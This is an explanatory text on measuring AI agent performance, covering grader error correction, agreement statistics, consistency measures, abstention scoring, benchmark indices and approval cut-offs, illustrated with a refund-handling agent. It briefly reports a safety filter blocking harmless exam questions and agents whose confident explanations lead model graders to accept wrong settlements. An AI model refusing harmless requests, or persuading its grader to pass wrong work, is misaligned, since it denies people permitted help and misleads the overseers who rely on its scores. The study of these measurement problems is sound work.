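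Designers can check a grader for both kinds of mistake before using it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had each task's author try to get a deliberately bad solution accepted, then write an unusual but valid one to see whether it failed. A language model also adjusts some tests to fit details such as an agent's function names. Cognition reports 81 percent fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, although it sells a coding agent and made the comparison itself. The refund company could test its grader in an afternoon with a charming reply that pays the wrong person and a curt one that pays the right person.

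### Would two experts agree?

A person's verdict is a measurement, and it can be wrong. Anthropic recommends items on which two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict, but such agreement can be hard even for specialists. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their projects had accepted, perhaps partly because they were reviewing old problems without their usual automated checks.

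Simple agreement is a poor way to check a grader when most of the work is good. Suppose an employee accepts 94 percent of settlements and a faulty program accepts everything. They agree 94 percent of the time, though the program has checked nothing. Cohen's *kappa*, a statistic for two graders, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

*A* is the observed agreement, and *C* is the agreement expected by chance given how often each grader accepts. Kappa is 1 when the graders agree perfectly, but here *A* and *C* are both 0.94, so kappa is zero.

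Many evaluators don't report any such figure. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. For scores used to decide whether a system goes into use, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can handle more than two graders and missing verdicts.

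If two employees keep disagreeing about scratched tables, the head of customer service can write a rule for them and have both employees grade those items again. This is better than dropping the items, which would improve agreement but remove much of the difficult work from the test.

### Correcting the score

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of correct work it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong work it rejects. Suppose the refund company uses a model grader that accepts 99 percent of correct settlements but rejects only 50 percent of wrong ones, because it often accepts a settlement that is explained confidently.

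Let *θ* be the true share of correct settlements and *p* the share that the grader accepts. The accepted settlements include correct ones and wrong ones that the grader missed:

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. For the refund agent,

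$$\theta = \frac{0.96 + 0.50 - 1}{0.99 + 0.50 - 1} = \frac{0.46}{0.49} \approx 0.939$$

The agent is right 93.9 percent of the time. By the company's cost formula, letting it work alone would lose about 90 cents a request, whereas using the uncorrected 96 percent would give a gain of 80 cents. A count of 1,000 settlements shows how the two rates fit together. About 939 are correct, and the grader accepts 929 of them. It also accepts about 31 of the 61 wrong ones, for a total of 960, or 96 percent.

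This grader gives the right verdict on 96 percent of settlements. But nearly all the settlements are correct, so that figure is a poor measure of how well it handles the wrong ones, which cost the company money. Its kappa against a perfect employee would be 0.58.

An uncorrected score can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates the accuracy of weaker systems and understates that of stronger ones. The refund grader switches from overstating to understating at a true accuracy of about 98 percent. An agent that never made a mistake would score 99 percent, and one that was always wrong would score 50 percent.

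When METR divides by 0.68, it applies the same correction with the specificity set to 1. This assumes that all the human-written patches deserved approval and that the maintainers never approved a bad one. If either assumption is wrong, the share of AI patches that deserved approval is lower than METR's adjusted figures.

### Estimating the two error rates

The company doesn't know its grader's sensitivity and specificity in advance. To estimate them, an employee has to grade a sample of settlements without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose the sample contains 100 correct settlements, of which the grader accepts 99, and 40 wrong ones, of which it rejects 20.

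A random sample of 140 would contain only about nine wrong settlements, too few to estimate specificity well. The company has to find more, perhaps among the trials of earlier versions of the agent. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the first results to decide how to divide the rest. But an earlier version's mistakes may be easier to catch, which would make the estimated specificity too high.

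Both estimates are uncertain, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. If *n* is the number of trials in the test, *m*₁ the number of correct settlements in the human-graded sample and *m*₀ the number of wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

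where *q*₁ is the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The first term under the root comes from the 200 test items, and the other two come from the human-graded sample. The result is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the uncorrected score. Lee and colleagues also give a 95 percent interval adjusted for small samples, which here runs from 85.5 to 100 percent. The company's best estimate is that the agent would lose money, but it could easily be wrong.

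Grading a larger sample by hand would help only a little. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would be 2.8 points, because the formula divides by 0.49. This divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the quality of the work. Raising the specificity from 50 to 95 percent would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points if the company knew the new rates exactly.

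For a single test of this size, the company would do better to skip the model grader. At $4 a trial, grading the sample of 140 by hand costs $560 and grading all 200 costs $800. Grading all 200 gives a standard error of 1.7 points, provided the employee makes no mistakes. An agent that loses 90 cents a request would lose the extra $240 in fewer than 300 requests. A model grader makes more sense when the company runs thousands of trials or repeats the test after every change to the agent's instructions.

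### Comparing systems with the same grader

Having paid for a human-graded sample, the company will want to use the same error rates for every agent it tests. Suppose a rival agent settles only 92 percent of requests correctly, but explains itself so persuasively that the grader rejects just 20 percent of its wrong settlements. Its uncorrected score is

$$0.92 \times 0.99 + 0.08 \times 0.80 \approx 0.975$$

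If the company corrects this with the first agent's error rates, it gets 96.9 percent and chooses the rival. But the rival would lose $2.40 a request, compared with 90 cents for the first agent.

Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data. Two models graded answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the academic test MMLU-Pro. On biology, one grader, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than chance. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both Gemma and Qwen, the less accurate of the two could come out ahead with high confidence. On math, where the graders' error rates were more similar for Gemma and Qwen, the corrected estimates were better.

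The correction can even make a comparison between systems less accurate. In one of Fiedler's simulations, two systems truly differed by 5 points, and a poor grader had a J of 0.3 for one of them. When its J for the other was 0.6, correcting both scores with shared error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each system and reporting it with the scores. If the values are far apart, the systems shouldn't share a correction.

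A safer method is to have an employee grade some of each agent's trials. Suppose the rival completes 1,000 trials and the grader accepts 97.5 percent of them. An employee checks a random 100 and finds 92 correct, while the grader accepted 98 of those. The grader overstated the success rate on the sample by 6 points, so subtracting 6 from 97.5 gives an estimate of 91.5 percent. Fiedler tested a refined version, PPI++, which adjusts the weight given to the grader's verdicts. It stayed reliable in the simulations where the shared correction failed, because it doesn't assume that the grader treats two systems alike.

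With this approach, the company needs a new human-graded sample for every agent. It also needs one whenever the supplier updates the model, since the new version's arguments for its wrong settlements may be more persuasive than the old version's.

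## Turning many results into one number

Once the company trusts its verdicts on individual trials, it still has to combine them. So far it has used the share of trials passed, which treats every failure as equally serious. Good results on one kind of request can also offset bad results on another, and every item has the same weight, however often such requests occur in live use. Any replacement will also require a judgment about which failures matter and how much.

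### When failures have different costs

On its planning page, the company assumed that every wrong settlement costs $76. Suppose it tests two agents on the same 200 items, and an employee works out what each mistake would really have cost. Agent A makes eight mistakes, and in two of them it refunds expensive furniture to the wrong person. Agent B makes twelve, all small overpayments.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
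|---|---|---|
| Correct settlements | 192 (96%) | 188 (94%) |
| Failures | 2 at $1,000 and 6 at $76 | 12 at $20 |
| Saved on correct settlements, at $4 each | $768 | $752 |
| Lost on failures | $2,456 | $240 |
| Average gain per request | −$8.44 | $2.56 |

By the share of correct settlements, A is the better agent. But A would lose the company $8.44 a request, while B would gain it $2.56. The last row is also an average, but of money instead of passes:

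$$\text{average gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Here *vᵢ* is what the company gains or loses on item *i*, compared with having an employee review it. If all failures cost the same, this average and the share correct always rank two agents the same way.

A's result depends heavily on two trials, so the company should ask whether they were bad luck. If A's other mistakes stay as frequent as they were in the test, A breaks even when about one request in 630 leads to a $1,000 loss. In the test, two requests in 200 did. The low end of the Wilson interval for that rate is about one in 360, which is still above the break-even rate, so A probably loses money.

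B's clean record is only weak evidence that its expensive failures are rare. B would break even if about one request in 390 went wrong at a cost of $1,000, and an agent with that failure rate would get through 200 items without an expensive failure 60 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that B's rate is lower, the company would need about 1,170 items with no expensive failure. It would be cheaper to send every claim over $100 to an employee, which limits how much money the agent can give away in one mistake.

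The average gain in dollars isn't enough to judge an agent by when the company owes acceptable service to each group of customers. Suppose 20 of the 200 items come from customers who write in Spanish, and an agent gets 12 of those right and all 180 of the others. It is right 96 percent of the time overall, and at $76 a failure it gains an average of 80 cents a request. But it gets 40 percent of the Spanish requests wrong. If the head of customer service thinks that is unacceptable however much money the agent gains, the company needs a separate minimum score for those customers.

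### One success in several tries, or success every time

If an agent succeeds on an item with probability *p*, and its tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *pᵏ*. Evaluators call the first pass@*k* and the second pass^*k*. They have to calculate both for each item and then average, because the overall success rate doesn't determine either one. The earlier example gave an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time a 42 percent chance of three successes in a row, which holds only if its success rate is the same on every item. If an agent instead always succeeds on three-quarters of the items and always fails on the rest, its overall success rate is still 75 percent, but so are its pass@3 and pass^3.

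In practice nobody knows *p*. An evaluator runs *n* trials of an item, counts the *c* successes, and considers every way of choosing *k* of the trials:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If five of six trials succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six trials. All 15 include at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only five include nothing but successes, so pass^4 is one-third.

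Success in at least one try is the right measure when someone can easily recognize the good attempt. For example, a mathematician with a program that checks proofs can run a system a hundred times and keep whichever proof passes. The measure doesn't suit the refund company, because it can't pay a customer several times and keep only the best payment.

Measuring whether an agent succeeds on every try suits work that a single failure ruins. If the company's bank rejected a whole batch of 50 refunds because one was wrong, an agent that was right 99 percent of the time would get only about 61 percent of its batches through. Anthropic recommends this measure for agents that deal with customers, who expect them to work every time. It only partly suits the refund decision, because the company's losses add up request by request, and the average gain already includes the loss from each failure. Consistency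 would matter more if customers left after their first wrong refund. With 96 percent accuracy and independent failures, about 18 percent of customers who make five requests a year would leave within the year.

The two measures can be far apart even for the best models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with widely shared social-media posts about leading models' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions that were simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout, and again kept only those that some model had failed.

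Four people tried each original question with pen and paper. If fewer than three solved it, Kelly and colleagues dropped the question and its variants. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and unfaithful variants then removed 115 of the 251 remaining families, leaving 136 families of four questions each in the final test.

Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On average, they had an 86 percent chance of answering all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in all.

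| Model | One try | All 4 tries at one question | All 16 tries at a family | All 16, if every try failed independently at the one-try rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is much lower than the actual results because the failures are concentrated on certain questions. Astra almost always gets the same few questions wrong and almost always gets the rest right. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the 16-try measure comes from questions a model always failed, and the other half from questions it sometimes failed.

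Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on 16. Both figures are correct, but few people will ask the same thing 16 times, so the larger one is a poor measure of the difference in everyday usefulness. The questions also aren't a sample of everyday use, since each was included only if some model had failed it. The 86 percent doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, because the people, who averaged 90.8 percent on the original questions in the final test, had only one attempt each.

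The overall figure also doesn't show where the failures are. Mistakes in reading images made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. On the 16-try measure, the nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent for text-only families and 64 to 89 percent for families with images. If the refund agent has to judge photographs of scratched tables, the company should score items with photographs separately.

### Consistency without success

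Measuring success in every try still mixes how often an agent succeeds with how much its results vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two by scoring an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 0.36. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, but so does one that always fails, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate.

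This is one of twelve measures the Princeton team uses, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an earlier check. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, changed the data format, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

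Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. The study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and its newest models are older than Astra and Opus 5.5, so it is better evidence of the past trend than of the reliability of agents a company can buy now.

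Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave safety out because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1 percent of the time if it behaves well the other 99 percent. They treat safety as a separate constraint that an agent must meet.

But their safety score is itself an average. It multiplies the frequency of rule violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Suppose Agent A's two $1,000 mistakes count as high and all the other mistakes by both agents count as low. A scores 1 − 3.5/200, or 0.983, and B scores 1 − 3/200, or 0.985. The scores are almost identical because the scale treats the worst failure as only four times as bad as the mildest, when it costs 50 times as much. The company would do better to weight mistakes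 by its own costs.

### When the system declines to answer

An agent that recognizes a doubtful request can hand it to an employee, so the scoring rule has to give that choice a value. In this example, each wrong settlement costs $76, and handing over a request is worth $0 compared with review.

| Agent's behavior on 200 requests | Share of all requests it settles correctly | Share of its own settlements that are correct | Gain per request |
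|---|---|---|---|
| Settles all 200, 192 correctly | 96% | 96% | $0.80 |
| Hands over 20 and settles 180, 178 correctly | 89% | 98.9% | $2.80 |
| Hands over 190 and settles 10, all correctly | 5% | 100% | $0.20 |

The agent that never asks for help scores best on the first measure, and the one that hardly does any work scores best on the second. The agent in the middle row is worth the most money.

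More generally, suppose a rule gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and takes away *λ* points for a wrong answer. A system that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When *λ* is zero, as in a plain accuracy score, a guess can only raise the score. For the refund company, a mistake costs 19 times what a correct settlement saves, so *λ* is 19 and the agent should settle a request only if it is at least 95 percent likely to be right.

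*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports results under several such rules. Its accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *λ* is 1. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly, or declined.

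Leading models differ widely on this last measure. The rate is 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79 percent, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 percent of questions it doesn't get right, so it must be about 57 percent, close to Astra's.

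Whether Fable is the best choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A more cautious model might get 50 percent right and 2 percent wrong and decline the rest, for a hallucination rate of 4 percent. Its net score would be 48, below Fable's 67. But if the penalty for a wrong answer is 19 times the credit for a right one, as in the refund decision, Fable's total per 100 questions is 79 − 228, or −149, while the cautious model's is 50 − 38, or 12. The cautious model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 2.9 times the credit.

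Even a one-point penalty has changed how systems rank. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first on accuracy but third on net score, behind Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5.1. In 2026, before Fable 5.2 appeared, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy and GPT-6 Astra first on net score, by 44 to 43, which is too small a lead to choose a supplier by. The penalty also reveals progress that accuracy barely reflects. In a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra was only 4 points more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its hallucination rate was 51 percent, down from 92.

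Declining isn't always prudent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5's response in 1.6 percent of tries. Kelly and colleagues count these refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. Counting them as successes would raise the model's 16-try result from 63.0 to 67.4 percent. The refund company should likewise distinguish an agent that hands over a difficult dispute from one that refuses to discuss a broken kitchen knife.

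### Merging several tests into an index

A buyer who looks at several benchmarks often wants a single ranking. In the next invented example, three agents take separate tests of refund amounts, identity checks and written replies.

| Agent | Refund amounts | Identity checks | Written replies | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 98 | 97 | 70 | 88.3 | 1.67 |
| D | 92 | 80 | 99 | 90.3 | 2.33 |
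| E | 94 | 93 | 80 | 89.0 | 2.00 |

D has the best average score because its excellent replies make up for its poor identity checks. C has the best average rank because it comes first on two of the three tests. If the company requires at least 90 on both refund amounts and identity checks, and at least 75 on replies, only E qualifies.

Averaging scores assumes that a point is worth the same on every test. D ranks ahead of E only because its 19-point lead on politeness outweighs letting through 13 more impostors in every 100, a trade the company would probably not accept. Averaging ranks avoids comparing points, but it ignores the size of each lead, and the result can depend on which other agents are tested. Suppose two agents are added that are worse than the others at refunds and identity checks but slightly better than C at writing replies. C falls from third to fifth on replies and its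 average rank becomes 2.33, while E's stays at 2.00. This moves E ahead of C, though neither agent has changed.

Minimums suit requirements that the company won't trade away, but a good agent can miss one by chance. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of three tests, and the results are independent, it passes all three only 73 percent of the time.

In 2024 Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt showed that this instability is a general problem for benchmarks that combine several tasks. They treated the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no reasonable way of combining voters' rankings can always prevent a third candidate from affecting the order of two others. Zhang and Hardt measured how much the rankings of the best models differed between tasks in existing benchmarks, and how much the final ranking moved after changes that ought not to matter.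 The more diverse the tasks were, the less stable the final ranking was. An index maker can therefore get a more stable ranking by choosing tests that rank models similarly, but the extra tests then add little information.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a current example of a diverse index. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on October 27, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. At launch, six different models led at least one of its nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Gemini 4 Argon with 50. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had reported Astra and Argon tied at 53 at the same effort settings. Version 5 added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three. These changes were substantial, unlike the trivial ones that Zhang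 and Hardt studied, and the firm had good reasons for them, including a larger share of private questions. But a buyer using the index to choose between Astra and Argon would have seen a tie become a seven-point gap because the firm changed the set of tests.

The weights matter as much as the tests. Argon had the top score, 78 percent, on AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office work across several business applications. That test is probably the closest of the nine to handling refunds, but it counts for only 5 percent of the index, half as much as a set of 40 research-level physics problems. Under Artificial Analysis's methodology, avoiding wrong answers on AA-Omniscience also counts for 5 percent, so reducing a hallucination rate from 59 to 4 percent would add only 2.75 points to the index.

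The tests inside the index also have different scoring rules. AutomationBench-AA scores a model by the share of objectives it completes. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists 1,275 criteria for its 100 documents, or about 13 each. If a model had a 92 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would score about 34 percent, slightly above October's leading score of 33 percent. So if one model scores 33 percent on GDP.pdf and another scores 78 percent on AutomationBench-AA, we can't tell from those scores which is better at its job.

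Publishing the component scores along with the total lets buyers apply their own weights. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, does this for Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. The software engineering scores are more relevant to a company that wants a programming assistant.

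## Setting the cut-off and the decision rule

However the refund company combines its results, someone has to compare the final score with a cut-off. The required accuracy of 95 percent depends only on costs, while the cut-off is a choice about how to act on an uncertain score. The two could be equal if a test measured the agent's true accuracy exactly. Because no test does, the head of customer service has to decide how strongly to guard against approving an agent that falls short of 95 percent, and how strongly to guard against rejecting one that meets it.

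### From costs to a cut-off

Let *p* be the probability, given the test result, that the agent is below the required level. Letting it work alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false pass, *C*ₚ. Keeping review has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false fail, *C*_f. Letting the agent work alone is therefore cheaper when

$$p\,C_p < (1-p)\,C_f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{C_f}{C_p + C_f}$$

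*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives this rule for factories, which often have to judge from a few dozen parts whether a production process is good enough. For the refund company, a false pass costs $4 a request and a false fail costs $2.40 a request, so the highest acceptable probability that the agent is bad is 2.40/6.40, or 37.5 percent.

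To turn this probability into a score, Jiang and Yang add a margin to the required level:

$$\text{cut-off} = \text{required level} + k \times \text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error, and *k* comes from the normal distribution. An agent that is exactly 95 percent correct has a standard error of 1.54 points on 200 items. If the company knows nothing about the agent except its score, the cut-offs are approximately these:

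| Cost of a false pass, compared with a false fail | Approve if the probability of a bad agent is below | *k* | Cut-off on 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0 | 190 |
| 1.67 times (the planning page) | 37.5% | 0.32 | 191 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.28 | 194 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.64 | 196 |

The company's existing cut-off of 97 percent, or 194 correct, makes sense if a false pass is about nine times as bad as a false fail, though nobody at the company has claimed that it is. On a test of 400 items, where the standard error is smaller, the same cut-off would make sense if a false pass were about 29 times as bad. A company that doubles the number of items and keeps the same percentage therefore becomes much more cautious, perhaps without noticing.

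The rule treats every false pass as an equal loss, but an agent that is 94 percent correct loses 80 cents a request and one that is 90 percent correct loses $4. The company's formula, 4 − 80*e*, accounts for this difference. Because the formula is a straight line, the expected gain depends only on the expected error rate, and the company should approve the agent whenever that rate is below 5 percent. If the company starts with no opinion about the error rate, a standard estimate after nine mistakes in 200 items is (9 + 1)/(200 + 2), or 4.95 percent, and after ten mistakes it is 5.4 percent. This also puts the cut-off at 191 correct answers. A higher cut-off needs a further reason, such as a concern that angry customers will cost more than the formula assumes.

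Choosing the cut-off that gives the right verdict most often assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy is the right measure of a yes-or-no classifier only when this assumption holds. Yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 conferences they reviewed. When people can agree only on a range for the relative harm of the two errors, Flores and colleagues suggest assessing the classifier over that range alone.

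The refund company can do something similar. Suppose the head of customer service is sure only that a false pass costs between two and ten times as much as a false fail. The cut-off is 192 if the ratio is two and 195 if it is ten. An agent with 195 or more correct should pass and one with 191 or fewer should fail, wherever the ratio falls in that range. The exact ratio affects the decision only if the score is 192, 193 or 194.

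### A lenient rule and a strict one

The best way to understand a decision rule is to work out what it would do to agents of known quality. These are the chances that each cut-off would approve an agent on 200 independent items:

| True accuracy | Gain per request | Approve at 190 | Approve at 194 | Approve at 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$4.00 | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 94% | −$0.80 | 34% | 4% | under 1% |
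| 95% | $0 | 58% | 12% | 3% |
| 97% | $1.60 | 96% | 61% | 28% |
| 98% | $2.40 | 99.7% | 89% | 63% |

A cut-off of 190 approves a third of the agents that are 94 percent correct. Raising it to 196 rejects nearly all of them, but also rejects 72 percent of the agents that are 97 percent correct.

If an agent is equally likely to be 94 or 97 percent correct, the lenient rule gains an average of 63 cents a request. The strict rule gains only 22 cents because it makes the company pay for reviews it doesn't need. The strict rule is better only if the company is more than 80 percent sure beforehand that it has the 94 percent agent, or if that agent would lose more than about $3.25 a request instead of 80 cents.

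The company could approve agents that score 196 or more, refuse those below 190, and test the ones in between on more items. It should write the rule down in advance, because retesting only the agents that fail makes a rule more lenient. Under the rule of 190, an agent that is 94 percent correct has a 34 percent chance of passing a single test, but if its supplier is allowed three attempts on fresh items, it has a 71 percent chance of passing at least one.

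### Systems close to the limit

In the table, an agent that is exactly 95 percent correct has a 58 percent chance of being approved when the cut-off is 190. A bigger test doesn't fix this, because the chance only falls toward 50 percent as items are added. With 2,000 items and a cut-off of 1,900, it is about 53 percent. Jiang and Yang proved in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) that the same holds for a common measure of factory quality. When a process is exactly at the limit, its measured value is about equally likely to fall above or below it, however many parts the factory measures.

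More data narrows the range of processes for which the verdict is close to a coin toss, but halving that range takes four times as many items because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Jiang and Yang found that near-limit cases were common among 880 manufactured dimensions, and they think this may be because factories balance quality against cost. AI suppliers might do the same if customers announce a cut-off, since accuracy beyond it earns them nothing extra.

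When the verdict on an agent is a coin toss, how much that matters depends on how accurate the agent is. The refund company breaks even if it lets an agent that is 95 percent correct work alone, so either verdict is fine. With a cut-off of 194, the coin toss applies instead to agents that are about 97 percent correct, and rejecting one of those costs the company $1.60 a request.

Metrologists, who study measurement, call the gap between the limit and the cut-off a *guard band*. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) describes how the international guide JCGM 106 uses guard bands to control the risks of false acceptance and false rejection. If a steel rod must be no longer than 100 millimeters and the gauge may be off by 0.2, a careful buyer accepts only rods that measure 99.8 or less. The cut-off can also be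 looser than the limit, as when police fine drivers only if the radar shows several miles an hour over the speed limit, because they have decided that fining an innocent driver is worse than missing a guilty one.

A guard band covers random error in the measurement, but it doesn't correct bias, such as when the grader accepts wrong answers that are stated confidently. The company should remove bias before adding the guard band.

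In the EPA planning process that the company borrowed, a team first decides where the burden of proof lies. It picks a *baseline condition*, which it will keep believing unless the data make it very unlikely. It is supposed to pick the condition that would be worse to reject wrongly. Then it marks out a *gray region* on the other side of the limit, where it accepts frequent errors because they do little harm.

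In EPA's example, a permit allows an average of 100 parts per million of a contaminant. If the team presumes that the level is acceptable, the gray region runs from 100 to 120. At 110, the team may well miss the violation. At 120 the health risk becomes serious, so the team allows only a 10 percent chance of missing the violation, and at 160 only 5 percent. If the team instead presumes a violation, with the same limit and measurements, the gray region runs from 80 to 100, and a compliant site at 90 will probably get the wrong verdict.

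The refund company did something like this when it planned for 630 items. It presumed that the agent wasn't good enough and used a gray region from 95 to 97 percent correct. EPA notes that some regulations guard against only one kind of error, by comparing the end of a confidence interval with the limit. Approving at 196 also guards against only one kind, approving bad agents, and sets no limit on how many good ones it rejects.

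### The best of ten

So far the company has tested one agent at a time. If it tests ten and takes the one with the highest score, the winner's score will be too high even if every single test was fair. Suppose all ten are truly 95 percent correct and their luck is independent. The highest of ten scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

$$95 + 1.54 \times 1.54 \approx 97.4 \text{ percent}$$

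An exact calculation for 200 items gives 97.2. Each of these agents has a 12 percent chance of reaching the cut-off of 194, but the chance that at least one of the ten reaches it is 73 percent. The company would then approve an agent that gains it nothing, because the agent's score suggests a gain of about $1.90 a request.

Engineers who try ten sets of instructions on the same agent and keep the best are making the same selection as someone choosing among agents from ten suppliers. The effect is smaller if the ten versions tend to fail the same items, because their scores then rise and fall together.

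The company could set a stricter cut-off, but to keep the chance of approving any of ten such agents below 5 percent, it would have to require 198 correct. An agent that is 98 percent correct would then pass only 24 percent of the time. It's much better to test the winner again on items that played no part in choosing it. Its expected score on those items is 95 percent, so the usual cut-off works as intended. The company can use the items it kept away from its engineers for this test.

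### When nobody can put a price on the errors

The cost rule needs at least a rough ratio of costs, and sometimes people can't agree on one. Suppose the agent must also write to upset customers. Nobody at the company knows what a cold reply costs, but experienced employees can recognize one.

Testing organizations have long had this problem with professional exams, and many use a method named after the psychologist William Angoff. Each judge imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to pass and estimates, for each item, the probability that this person would succeed. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the average of these sums becomes the standard. For 40 letters from upset customers, three employees might arrive at totals of 31, 33 and 35, which would set the standard at 33 out of 40, or 82.5 percent. Judges often discuss their estimates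 and revise them after seeing how real candidates did.

The result is a required level based on judgment rather than costs, so the company still has to decide on a margin. The spread from 31 to 35 also shows that the standard is uncertain by a letter or two. The method was designed for people, and a barely competent employee usually fails the hard letters and passes the easy ones. An AI agent might answer a complicated dispute very well and then congratulate a widow on her purchase, so it could reach 33 with a pattern of mistakes that none of the judges had in mind. The judges should therefore mark any letters that the agent must not fail, whatever its total.

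Another approach is to compare the system with whatever people use now. The company could have employees settle the same 200 requests and require the agent to do at least as well. This avoids demanding a perfection that no one has achieved, but the comparison has its own uncertainty. If the employees get 193 right and the agent 191, the difference is one percentage point with a standard error of about two, which is too small to show who is more accurate. The baseline can also be too low, since an agent that matches a badly trained department will repeat its error rate.

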